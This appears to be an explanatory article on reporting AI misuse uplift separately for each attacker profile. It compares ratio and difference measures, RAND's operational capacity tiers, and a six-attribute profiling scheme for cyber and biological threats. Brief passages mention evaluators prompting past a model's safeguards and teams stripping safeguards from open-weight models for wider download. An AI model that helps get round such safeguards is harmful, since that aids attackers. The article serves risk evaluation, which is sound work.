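# Reporting AI uplift by the attacker's skill and resources

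## What does an uplift figure measure, and why does it depend on the attacker?

In AI safety, uplift is how much access to an AI system changes an attacker's chance of success, speed or reach, measured against a stated baseline of what the same attacker could do with the other tools available. The term is used mainly in studying misuse, such as when someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. AI developers test for uplift before they release their strongest models, and many have published capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they will add safeguards or restrict release. Results are often published as one figure for the whole model. But the same model can greatly improve one attacker's chances while barely changing another's, so some researchers now want uplift reported separately for each kind of attacker.

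A threat-actor profile describes an attacker by skill, knowledge, team, equipment and materials, money and time. For an attacker with profile x, uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift(x) = P(success | AI, x) − P(success | no AI, x)

The vertical bar means "given". Uplift stated this way, for one profile, is called conditional uplift. The same two probabilities also give a ratio, P(success | AI, x) ÷ P(success | no AI, x), and people call both measures "uplift".

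*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations use the term "uplift". RAND, a research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) reserved it for harmful tasks by bad actors, while OpenAI has applied it to changes between one model version and the next, with no human in the comparison. The guidelines also distinguish the effect of having access to a system from the effect of using it. The effect of access can be smaller, because some people in a trial barely use the tool they are given.

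### Difference or ratio

Consider three invented attackers and one AI system.

| Attacker | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points |
| Trained team | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 15 points |
| State programme | 80% | 84% | 1.05 | 4 points |

The novice gains the most when uplift is measured as a ratio but the least when it is measured as a difference, which puts the team first. The AI system and the attackers are the same in both rankings.

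Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for expressing uplift as a ratio. A ratio has no units, so a gain in accuracy on one task can be compared with a gain in speed on another. Readers with no statistics can also understand "five times better". If the unaided person has no chance of success, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues consider this useful because it flags that the system has made a harmless person dangerous, and they would give such cases the closest scrutiny.

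The flag is crude, though, because it is the same for a rise from zero to one in a million as for a rise from zero to one in two. When the baseline is close to zero, the ratio also depends on a number that hardly anyone can measure. If the novice's true baseline were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the ratio would double to 20, while the difference would move only from 0.9 to 0.95 percentage points. A trial would need many thousands of novices to tell those two baselines apart. A high baseline limits how large the ratio can be. An attacker who already succeeds 80% of the time cannot have a ratio above 1.25, even with a perfect assistant.

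The argument for reporting the difference is that safety decisions have to weigh how likely and how severe a harm is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines risk thresholds in those terms, and a ratio alone gives neither. A tenfold rise in a very rare danger may kill fewer people than a rise of a few per cent in a common one. For decisions about harm this seems the better argument, but the difference can also mislead. A rise of 0.9 points looks negligible, but it may not be if there are many novices. It is safest to print both probabilities, because readers can then work out either measure.

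Most published uplift ratios compare scores on a safe stand-in task, because nobody can ethically run the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.5 for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 on drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon, which means the plans scored 2.5 times as high with the model's help. It does not mean an attack would be 2.5 times as likely to succeed, and how plan scores relate to the chance of success is an open question.

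### Without AI, or without this AI?

The second probability in the formula depends on the baseline chosen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets the baseline at little or no use of language models, and calls whatever the models add to it marginal risk. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" but gives no figure for "material". The usual comparison is narrower still for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging such releases by their marginal risk over existing technology, but found too little research to do so for most kinds of misuse. A year later, the *International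 AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement on the principle and included closed models among the alternatives to compare against. When OpenAI was preparing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared it with models that people could already obtain, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2.

A comparison with no AI measures everything AI has added, while a comparison with existing models measures only what one more release adds. Both are legitimate, but the second can hide a large cumulative increase, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a "boiling frog" dynamic. If five releases in a row each multiply the novice's chance by about 1.6, they raise it from 0.1% to 1% in total, but each release shows only a modest increase over the one before. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations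 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns against approving each open-weight release by comparison with the last. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary systems.

The baseline also varies with the attacker. Without the model, a novice would rely on a search engine, while a state programme could use its own specialists and perhaps its own models. Two laboratories that assume different attackers can therefore run what looks like the same test and get figures that aren't comparable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls this "measuring a delta against a different zero".

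### Why the same help is worth more to some attackers

An attack usually has several steps, and all of them have to work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chance that the first step works by the chance that the second works given that the first did, and so on. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cyberattacks the same way.

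The invented figures can be explained by treating each attack as the product of two factors, knowing what to do and everything else (materials, equipment, hands-on skill, people and money). The explanation assumes that the AI system improves only the first factor.

- The novice's chance of getting the knowledge right rises from 5% to 50%, but everything else comes off only 2% of the time. The overall chance goes from 0.1% to 1%.
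- The team starts at 20% on knowledge and also reaches 50%. Its chance on everything else is 50%, so the overall chance goes from 10% to 25%.
- The state programme already gets the knowledge right about 94% of the time and rises to 99%. With 85% on everything else, it moves from roughly 80% to 84%.

The novice learns more from the model than the team does (45 points against 30), but the novice's chance of success rises far less. The ratio depends only on the step that the AI improves, while the difference also depends on all the other steps, because each point of extra knowledge is multiplied by the chance that the rest of the plan works. Even perfect advice could not raise this novice's chance of success above 2%, because it would not fix the other steps.

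Some steps can be completed by any of several routes, which changes the arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an intruder who can enter a network either by phishing, which means tricking someone into handing over access, or through a software flaw. If the two routes are independent and work with probabilities a and b, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The gain from a new route again depends on what the attacker already had. Adding a route that works half the time raises the chance of getting in from 10% to 55% for an attacker with a weak existing route, but only from 80% to 90% for one with a strong existing route.

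Each part of an attacker's profile affects the attack differently. Zhang points out that equipment and materials determine which steps an attacker can take at once and which must wait for a purchase or a theft. A larger team can divide the labour and survive the loss of a member. More time and money allow more tries. Suppose the trained team has time for one try, with a 25% chance of success. If the AI also halves the time each try takes, the team can try twice, and its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 44%, provided that the first failure neither exposes the team nor makes a second failure more likely.

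A more skilled attacker needs less advice but can use it better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. Experts in a neighbouring field may use a model to move into a new one, while specialists in the field itself mostly gain speed and breadth. If that is right, uplift may peak at intermediate skill, and a test on novices alone would miss the peak. The trial guidelines name subject expertise and familiarity with AI as the two traits most likely to change the result.

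All this assumes that the model only gives advice. A model that carries out steps itself, as coding agents do in cyberattacks, also supplies labour, so it can relieve a shortage that advice alone cannot.

### From one attempt to total harm

The chance of success per attempt is only one of the ways in which AI can add harm. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success:

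expected harm = N × P × h

AI can raise any of the three. It can bring in more attackers or let each try more often, make an attempt more likely to succeed, or make a success more damaging, for instance by putting a larger target within reach. These increases multiply. If 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is one. Doubling the number of novices adds one expected success, and raising their chance to 1% adds nine. Doing both adds 19, because the additional novices also have the higher chance.

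With the number of attempts fixed, and with arbitrary units for harm, the three invented attackers look like this:

| Attacker | Attempts | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Extra successes | Harm per success | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Trained teams | 20 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| State programme | 1 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 100 | 4 |
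| All together | 1,021 | 3.8 | 15.84 | 12.04 | | 43 |

Novices account for most of the extra successes, but teams account for most of the extra harm. The pooled ratio of successes is 15.84 ÷ 3.8, or about 4.2. It doesn't describe any of the attackers, since it is less than half the novice's ratio and well above the team's. It also changes with the mix of attackers, dropping to about 2.4 with 100 novices instead of 1,000, even though the AI system and every attacker's odds are unchanged. Pooling harm instead of successes gives a ratio of about 1.4 for the original crowd.

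Chan and colleagues expect some of this pattern to hold in the real world. States and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they start with more capability, but a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms because they have specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Lone actors gain information and help with troubleshooting, but physical execution still limits them. These are the reviewers' judgements rather than side-by-side measurements of the three groups, and they are a reason to take such measurements.

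Reports should therefore give uplift separately for each defined attacker profile, along with that profile's chance of success with and without AI. If they also give a pooled figure, they should state the mix of attackers behind it and never use it in place of the separate figures.

Zhang argues that organisations don't need a common list of attackers, which they might never agree on because they worry about different ones. Once each organisation has stated its attacker, a reader can at least see whether two results conflict or just concern different attackers.

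### What a profile leaves out

A profile describes what an attacker can do, not their motive. Some developers' policies use the label "terrorist", which conveys a motive but could describe either a teenager with a laptop or a cell with a trained chemist. For much the same reason, Zhang defines profiles without reference to identity or affiliation. Analysts should account for intent in the number of attempts. Millions of people may have the novice's abilities, but the example has 1,000 attempts because almost none of them want to attack anyone. Ability and intent are not wholly independent, since a tool that makes an attack look feasible may tempt people who would otherwise have dropped the idea. But this effect increases the number of attempts, and an analyst who also includes it in the chance of success will count it twice.

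The strength of the defence is also separate from the attacker's profile. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists society's preparedness, along with the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, as factors that affect risk apart from a model's abilities. In their methodology paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues sort scenarios by actor, target and type of attack, each on its own scale, and discard implausible combinations such as hobbyists against well-guarded military networks. Suppose a new safeguard stops 40% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, with or without AI. The trained team's chance of success falls from 10% to 6% without AI and from 25% to 15% with it. The ratio is still 2.5, but the difference has shrunk from 15 points to 9, although neither the team nor the AI system has changed. An uplift figure for a profile therefore holds only against a stated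 target with stated defences.

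## What are RAND's operational capacity tiers, and how well do they fit misuse?

To report uplift by attacker, an analyst first has to define the attackers, and researchers already borrow one set of definitions from computer security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on how AI companies could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, defines five operational capacity tiers. Each tier, from OC1 to OC5, sets a rough ceiling on people, skill, money, time and infrastructure. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) kept these definitions unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends RAND's work from weights to research ideas.

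| Tier | Typical attackers | People | Skill | Budget | Time | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | $1,000 | Days | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | $10,000 | Weeks | Personal attack infrastructure, no inside access |
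| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 10, or an insider | Experienced professionals; insiders have much less expertise | $1 million; insiders have far less | Months | Major attack infrastructure but no inside access; insiders have the reverse |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 | Experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
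| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art | $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The tiers rank operations, so the same attacker can appear in several of them. A capable group of hackers is at OC2 when it runs a low-priority attack and may be at OC3 when it spends months on one target. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. An analyst who writes "OC4 attackers" is therefore also assuming how much effort they will spend on the target. The tier names are only examples, and RAND's resource descriptions take precedence over them. RAND also treats the tiers as points on a continuum, not as distinct kinds of attacker.

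### What the tiers are for

RAND wrote the tiers to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop OC3 operations. Several AI companies had promised to protect their models in proportion to the danger the models posed, but had not set out concrete plans. RAND argued that if each company made its own assumptions about attackers, companies could have very different ideas of what counts as secure.

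The researchers listed 38 ways to get model weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting unknown software flaws. They asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each tier against an average technology company with basic security. They placed defences against each method in the lowest security level whose corresponding tier scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so the defences against them are needed only at the top two levels.

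RAND's tiers group attackers by what it takes to stop them, but an uplift report has to group them by how much an AI system changes their chances of success. Two attackers who are equally hard to stop may gain very different amounts from the same model.

### From stealing a model to misusing one

Researchers have nonetheless applied the tiers to misuse. Murray and colleagues use RAND's scale in the cyber risk models they built at the research organisation SaferAI, which cover attackers from low-skilled individuals writing phishing emails to states developing malware. They label their scenarios by tier, such as "OC3 Ransomware" and "OC4 Infrastructure – Disruption". The labels indicate roughly who is attacking, but RAND's feasibility scores don't apply to these scenarios because they are for attempts to steal weights from a technology company. A gang that would struggle against an AI laboratory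 may succeed against a small business.

Anterola and colleagues rebuilt the scale as attacker tiers, AT1 to AT5, for people who use AI against third parties. The tiers run from low-skilled attackers who work in high volume to operators at the level of a nation-state. They give no headcount or budget for any tier and define each one mainly by the attacks they assign to it.

| Tier | Attacks assigned to it |
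|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing for login details; intrusions with off-the-shelf malware |
| AT2 | Email fraud against businesses; affiliate ransomware against small and medium-sized firms |
| AT3 | Ransomware, network takeover and data theft against large organisations |
| AT4 | Chains of unknown software flaws used against well-defended organisations; attacks through a supplier |
| AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure; compromise on a national scale |

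Anterola and colleagues warn that these tiers are not equivalent to RAND's, since they changed the resource profiles, the assumed capabilities and the routes of attack. But the two scales are hard to keep apart, even in their paper. They expand "OC" as "offensive cyber", although RAND's term is operational capacity. They also take the step-by-step success rates in their AT3 example from SaferAI's OC3 scenario of ransomware against smaller firms. They list that scenario under AT3 when they compare scenarios, but their table of baseline harm puts ransomware against smaller firms in AT2. The word "affiliate" may mark a weaker gang that rents its software from others, but a reader cannot tell without resource figures.

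Defining a tier by its attacks also changes who belongs to it. Anterola and colleagues expect AI to draw less skilled people towards AT4 and AT5 attacks, and expect most of them to fail. For chains of unknown flaws, they assume that 20% of attempts succeed without AI but only 1% of the additional attempts that AI makes possible. The lower rate applies to a different group of people, so it does not mean that AI makes existing AT4 attackers worse. Because AT4 includes both elite teams and novices attempting attacks beyond their skill, it works as a category of attack but not as a profile of the attacker.

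A developer's safety policy may have to address both people who steal models and people who misuse them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines misuse as harm that threat actors cause with either deployed or stolen models. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers uplift to low to medium resourced actors, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). Most such actors probably could not carry out an OC3 theft, which looks like a reason to accept lighter security for the weights.

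That reasoning fails if the thief and the user are different people. RAND pointed out that running a stolen model takes little more than computing power, so an OC3 gang could steal one and pass it to people who could not have stolen it themselves. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google raised the security it recommends for models that reach this threshold to "Security Level 2+". Rijo reports that the document's change log ties the increase to protection "against non-state actors and insider threats". In RAND's terms, the most capable non-state actors and the insiders are both in OC3. Google may still judge a different level of security adequate, or decide that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

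### Money, staff and skill in one rank

RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, and that it simplified all of these into one scale. For an outside team of hackers, one rank can stand for money, headcount and time because all three measure nearly the same thing, paid skilled labour. If "days" means a week, "weeks" a month, "months" half a year and the "years" of OC5 three years, the budget in every tier comes to between about $50,000 and $330,000 per person per year, which is roughly what the staff would cost, even though the total budgets differ a millionfold.

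The rank works less well for an attacker who has a lot of one resource and little of another. A disgruntled employee with $500 and no attack infrastructure would be at OC1 by budget, but RAND places insiders at OC3 because of their access. It groups them with crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The measures needed only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets. This grouping is sensible for planning a defence, but it makes OC3 a poor unit for measuring uplift.

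Two hypothetical OC3 attackers must each get inside a network and then do technical work there. An AI system helps only with the technical work.

| Attacker | Gets inside | Technical work without AI | Technical work with AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% | 45% | 36 points |
| Crime syndicate | 20% | 80% | 90% | 16% | 18% | 2 points |
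| Best of both | 90% | 80% | 90% | 72% | 81% | 9 points |

The insider gains 18 times as much as the syndicate from the same system, so no single figure for OC3 could describe both. The last row represents an attacker who doesn't exist, with the insider's access and the syndicate's expertise. An analyst who used RAND's feasibility scores as a baseline would get something similar, because each score reflects the member of the tier who is best at that method. Defenders have good reason to plan for the best attacker at every step, but assuming that attacker in an uplift calculation sets the baseline too high for both the insider and the syndicate. Here it would hide most of the insider's gain.

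The skill in this example is knowledge of the organisation. An insider who is also an expert hacker would gain less from advice, but would still have no money or team. The OC3 label would not distinguish that person from the unskilled insider either.

A rich group with no expertise is even harder to place. If it has $5 million to spend, its budget is above OC3's limit and within OC4's, but its members lack even the limited professional expertise that RAND assumes at OC1. Ranking the group by its strongest resource puts it at OC4, ranking it by its weakest puts it at the bottom, and averaging puts it somewhere in the middle. RAND advises readers to choose the tier that fits best and adjust for the differences, so two analysts could choose different tiers.

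The choice matters because this group might gain a great deal from AI. If it already has equipment, time and people to carry out instructions, knowledge may be the main thing it lacks. An analyst who ranked it by its weakest resource would group it with hobbyists, who would gain less from the same advice because they lack much more than knowledge. For cyberattacks, the group could also hire hackers, which would move it towards the ordinary OC3 profile even without AI. A report would then have to compare the model with hired experts, and the uplift would be smaller.

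### What the scale lacks for biology

RAND's tiers describe people who break into computer systems. The skills listed for OC1 to OC3 all concern information security, and the higher tiers add intelligence gathering and physical operations. None of the definitions covers laboratory training, equipment or access to biological materials. RAND puts "well-resourced terrorist organizations" at OC3, but a group could meet that description with no member who has worked in a laboratory. Conversely, a trained virologist who cannot hack would not even reach OC1.

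The missing items are the ones on which a biological attack is most likely to fail. When Anterola and colleagues divided such an attack into six stages, they found information to be the main barrier in only the first. At the others the barriers are physical access, hands-on skill that is hard to learn from text, practical problems of delivery, and the institutions that watch for such attacks. They accordingly did not use their cyber tiers for biology. They adapted a separate four-step scale, BA1 to BA4, from earlier biosecurity work:

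- **BA1:** a novice with basic scientific education
- **BA2:** a semi-skilled person with training at about master's level
- **BA3:** an expert team with doctorates and access to a laboratory
- **BA4:** a state programme

This scale is closer to what determines success in biology, but it also combines skill and resources in a single tier. BA3 requires both doctoral expertise and laboratory access, so an unemployed scientist with no laboratory falls between BA2 and BA3. The scale also has no obvious place for the rich group with no expertise. If that group bought a well-equipped laboratory, it would have the laboratory access that BA3 requires but might still lack the education that defines BA1.

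Describing attackers by their resources can obscure differences between cyber and biology. At the rate implied by OC3, $1 million pays for roughly five hackers for a year. The same sum might equip a biology laboratory, but the group would still need someone able to work in it, and recruiting that person could expose the plan. A report that applied OC3 to both fields would seem to compare the same attacker in each, even though the two attackers would have little in common except their budget.

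### The case for a bundled scale

RAND's single scale has few enough levels to be usable. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, which would give 729 profiles even with only three levels per attribute, too many to run an uplift trial for each. Many profiles would be implausible or of little interest, but someone would still have to choose the few worth testing. RAND has already made that choice with its five tiers, which include attackers far stronger than the novices on whom many evaluations concentrate.

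The scale is also familiar. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts about a new kind of theft using the same five attackers that RAND had used two years earlier, which made the two sets of answers easier to compare. Companies and researchers who already use the tiers for security could use them to say which attackers they expect to stop from stealing a model and which they expect the model to help. In the original study, experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5, because so much about those two tiers is secret. Agreement on the lower tiers is useful for reporting uplift, since many of the attackers who concern developers have limited resources.

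These are good reasons to keep OC labels for cyber misuse, at least as headings. A figure for "OC3" would still need a stated target, and insiders should have a separate figure. The OC3 figure would also need to come from operations with roughly the people, money and time in RAND's definition. Otherwise, the label only makes results look comparable. For biology, the scale's familiarity is a drawback, because readers who know OC3 from computer security may wrongly assume that somebody has assessed the group's laboratory skills.

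## Which attributes should a profile of an attacker record?

An insider and a crime syndicate share a tier on RAND's scale, although the same AI system may help one far more than the other. Recording each resource on its own scale would distinguish them. Zhang proposes six scales: technical sophistication (here, skill with AI); prior domain knowledge, such as training in biology or hacking; organisational capacity; operational infrastructure; financial capacity; and time horizon. A profile gives the attacker's tier on each scale. The insider would have privileged access but no team and little money, while the syndicate would have a team, money and its own infrastructure. A rich group with no expertise, which is hard to place in a single ranking, would get a high tier for money and the lowest tier for knowledge.

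Zhang submitted the scheme as a master's capstone project at Tsinghua University in June 2026. It is not an adopted standard. Zhang drew the attributes from RAND's tiers, a later RAND report on AI agents in biology, a 2001 analysis of terrorism with unconventional weapons, and Lockheed Martin's model of the stages of a cyberattack.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
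| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts models through existing interfaces | Runs and controls own models | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes model weights directly | Goes beyond what the field thought possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows concepts, can follow protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Works and troubleshoots independently | Intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
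| Organisational capacity (C) | One person, or a cluster of two to four | About 4 to 12 people, informal leader | 12 to 30, defined roles | 30 to 100, central command | 100 or more, institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Purpose-built and self-controlled | Large-scale, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
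| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Zhang separates infrastructure from money because infrastructure covers what attackers already control, while money covers what they could still acquire.

Each attribute also affects how evaluators should design a test. Zhang suggests that evaluators simulating an attacker at S1 try only prompts that get round a model's safeguards, while those simulating an attacker at S4 might fine-tune the model. The attacker's domain knowledge determines which steps evaluators can solve for participants in advance. The attacker's money and time affect how many attempts to allow. An evaluator who counts a success if any of 100 attempts works is assuming a more patient or better-funded attacker than an evaluator who allows five.

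### Where the cut-offs come from

Zhang set the money tiers by looking for clusters in what past attackers had spent, in 2026 dollars. The main source is Oftedal's study of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The upper tiers rest on a few famous cases. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000, the Conti ransomware gang spent about $6 million in a year, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary. It is also very wide, and would include both Aum Shinrikyo and a state operation costing $1 billion. All these figures are for what attackers spent, whereas the attribute is meant to capture what they could have spent, and a plotter who needed only $5,000 may have had much more.

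Zhang takes planning times from Smith, Gruenwald and Damphousse's data on American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016, in which only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable information. About 5% of those took less than a day to plan, one in five took up to ten days, and 98% took no more than three years. Zhang gives the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the cases, as 20 to about 95 days, but also divides the cases into quarters at 20, 95 and 285 days, which would make the range 20 to 285 days. The discrepancy changes how many plots fall in the top tier, those that took more than six months. Between a quarter and a half did if the quarters are right, but fewer than a quarter did if the stated range is right.

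For cyberattacks, the security company Mandiant records dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before someone detects the intrusion. In 2025 the median was 14 days, and about 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less. Dwell time leaves out preparation and depends partly on how alert the defenders are, so it is weak evidence of how long attackers are willing to work. Zhang acknowledges that the two datasets cover different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies.

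The organisational tiers follow Kilberg's classification of terrorist groups, which is based on 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. Successive tiers add leadership, then defined roles, then central command, then institutional memory. Their headcount ranges overlap, so a group of exactly four, 12, 30 or 100 people fits two tiers. An analyst would have to place such a group by its structure, which may be unknown if the group is hypothetical.

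### Two "moderately capable" attackers

Zhang fills in the scheme for two invented attackers.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S2: little experience beyond consumer AI interfaces | S3: intermediate fluency with AI |
| Domain knowledge | P3: graduate training in microbiology | P2: limited knowledge of the target |
| Organisation | C1: works alone | C2: five people, informal leader |
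| Infrastructure | I2: shared university laboratory | I3: rented infrastructure, commercial exploit tools |
| Money | F1: under $1,000 | F3: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | T4: one to six months | T2: a day to a week |

The two profiles differ on all six attributes, yet their tiers average 2.2 and 2.5. Tiers are ranks, so these averages have no exact meaning, but reducing each profile to one label is similar to averaging its tiers. Zhang points out that "moderately capable" would describe both attackers without showing what each needs.

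The researcher already knows the field, so Zhang expects an AI system to help mainly with planning and logistics. A suitable test would set long planning tasks for participants with doctoral or postdoctoral training. The criminals have money and tools but know little about their target, so Zhang would measure how much a model speeds up their research over several sessions. If evaluators swapped the two tests, they might find little uplift for either attacker and miss the help each would get.

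### Would two analysts choose the same tiers?

Zhang's examples suggest that they might not. The researcher knows only consumer AI interfaces, which matches the definition of S1, but Zhang assigns S2, whose members run their own models. The criminal group has "intermediate" fluency with AI, which is the name of S2, but Zhang assigns S3. Zhang also assigns the group I3, which requires attackers to control their own infrastructure, but the group rents its infrastructure. Rented resources belong in I2 if access is restricted and in I1 if anyone can rent them. Three of the 12 codes thus conflict with the descriptions beside them. A fourth is debatable, because a trained microbiologist with a laboratory place may well be able to troubleshoot independently, which is P4.

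A difference of one tier can change which model an evaluator gives participants. To represent a researcher at S1, the evaluator would give them a public chatbot with the provider's safeguards and monitoring. A researcher at S2 could run a downloaded model that no company monitors, so a test at that tier could use one. The two tests could produce quite different uplift figures for what Zhang describes as one person.

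Having six scales also makes it harder for analysts to agree on a whole profile. If two analysts chose the same tier 80% of the time on each scale, and their disagreements on different scales were independent, they would agree on the whole profile only about 26% of the time (0.8^6). Even at 90% per scale, they would agree on just over half of all profiles.

Zhang reports no test of whether raters agree, though one would take little work. Several analysts could separately code the same 20 or so written descriptions and publish how often their ratings matched on each scale. Clearer rules would probably fix some of the mismatches, such as those over how to code rented servers.

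A shared list of attributes will not produce agreement by itself. Zhang, who argues for such a list, cites a comparison by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon of six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record. The correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes the agencies assessed contributed 38% of the divergence, so a common list would not have removed the other 62%.

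### How other schemes divide attackers

Cybersecurity analysts already have a common vocabulary for describing attackers. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats, has separate lists for an attacker's type, role and sophistication. The 13 types mix motives with positions, as in "terrorist", "crime-syndicate" and "insider-disgruntled", and one attacker can have several types. The seven levels of sophistication run from "none", for people who use tools they do not understand, to "strategic", for states that can plant weaknesses in products before anyone buys them.

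OASIS Open keeps skill separate from resources because an innovative attacker may have very few resources, while an unskilled one may have those of a crime ring. But the top levels of its skill scale also depend on resources. "Innovators" are typically well-funded professionals working in teams, and "strategic" attackers are states. A brilliant attacker working alone with no money would probably be rated no higher than "expert".

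STIX is designed for labelling attackers in shared intelligence, not for calibrating experiments. Zhang borrowed its scale of hacking skill and reworked it for AI skill, but STIX's list of roles would also be useful. It distinguishes people who write malicious software from those who run the infrastructure, pay for the attack or carry it out. These people may belong to different groups, whereas Zhang's profiles each describe a single group.

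The same problem arises with AI skill. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts potential misusers of open-weight models into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, but treats the interaction between these tiers as more important than any one of them. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An S1 rating would describe such a user's skill correctly but would not show that they have access to a model without safeguards. A profile therefore also needs to record which modified models are already in circulation.

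Rose, Moulange, Smith and Nelson (2024) set out a scheme for biology in *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse*, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Zhang, they separate individuals from groups and rate each on AI research, training foundation models, customising models and biological research. This divides AI skill more finely than Zhang's scheme, in which fine-tuning an existing model and training a new one from scratch both count as S4, although training from scratch costs far more.

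Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) follows Rose and colleagues in defining four groups of attackers. It defines each group by a combination of headcount, expertise and facilities.

| Group | People | Biological expertise | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable groups | Hundreds of researchers | PhD level, not world-class | Sophisticated but not state of the art |
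| Somewhat capable groups | Tens of researchers | PhD level in narrow fields | Possibly a university laboratory or similar |
| Highly skilled individuals | One | Post-doctoral, in specific fields | Limited access |
| Novices | Individuals | Below undergraduate level | Basic, at home |

Here "moderately capable" means an organisation with hundreds of scientists, while in Zhang's example it could mean one researcher or a gang of five. The graduate researcher fits none of the four groups, having too much training for a novice and too little for a highly skilled individual. A large, well-equipped organisation whose members know no biology doesn't fit any of them either.

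Four groups are still enough to suggest that uplift depends on the kind of help. The lab reports that experts expect considerable uplift from a model's scientific knowledge and reasoning for every group except novices, and from help with troubleshooting laboratory work for every group except the largest. These are hypotheses. The lab used automated benchmarks, which measure the model alone, and did not test people from each group.

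### Hands-on skill

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice or from colleagues and cannot fully pass on in writing. Zhang uses three kinds that the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could explain but usually leave out, such as a detail everyone in a laboratory takes for granted. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, like riding a bicycle. Communal knowledge comes from belonging to a group that shares it.

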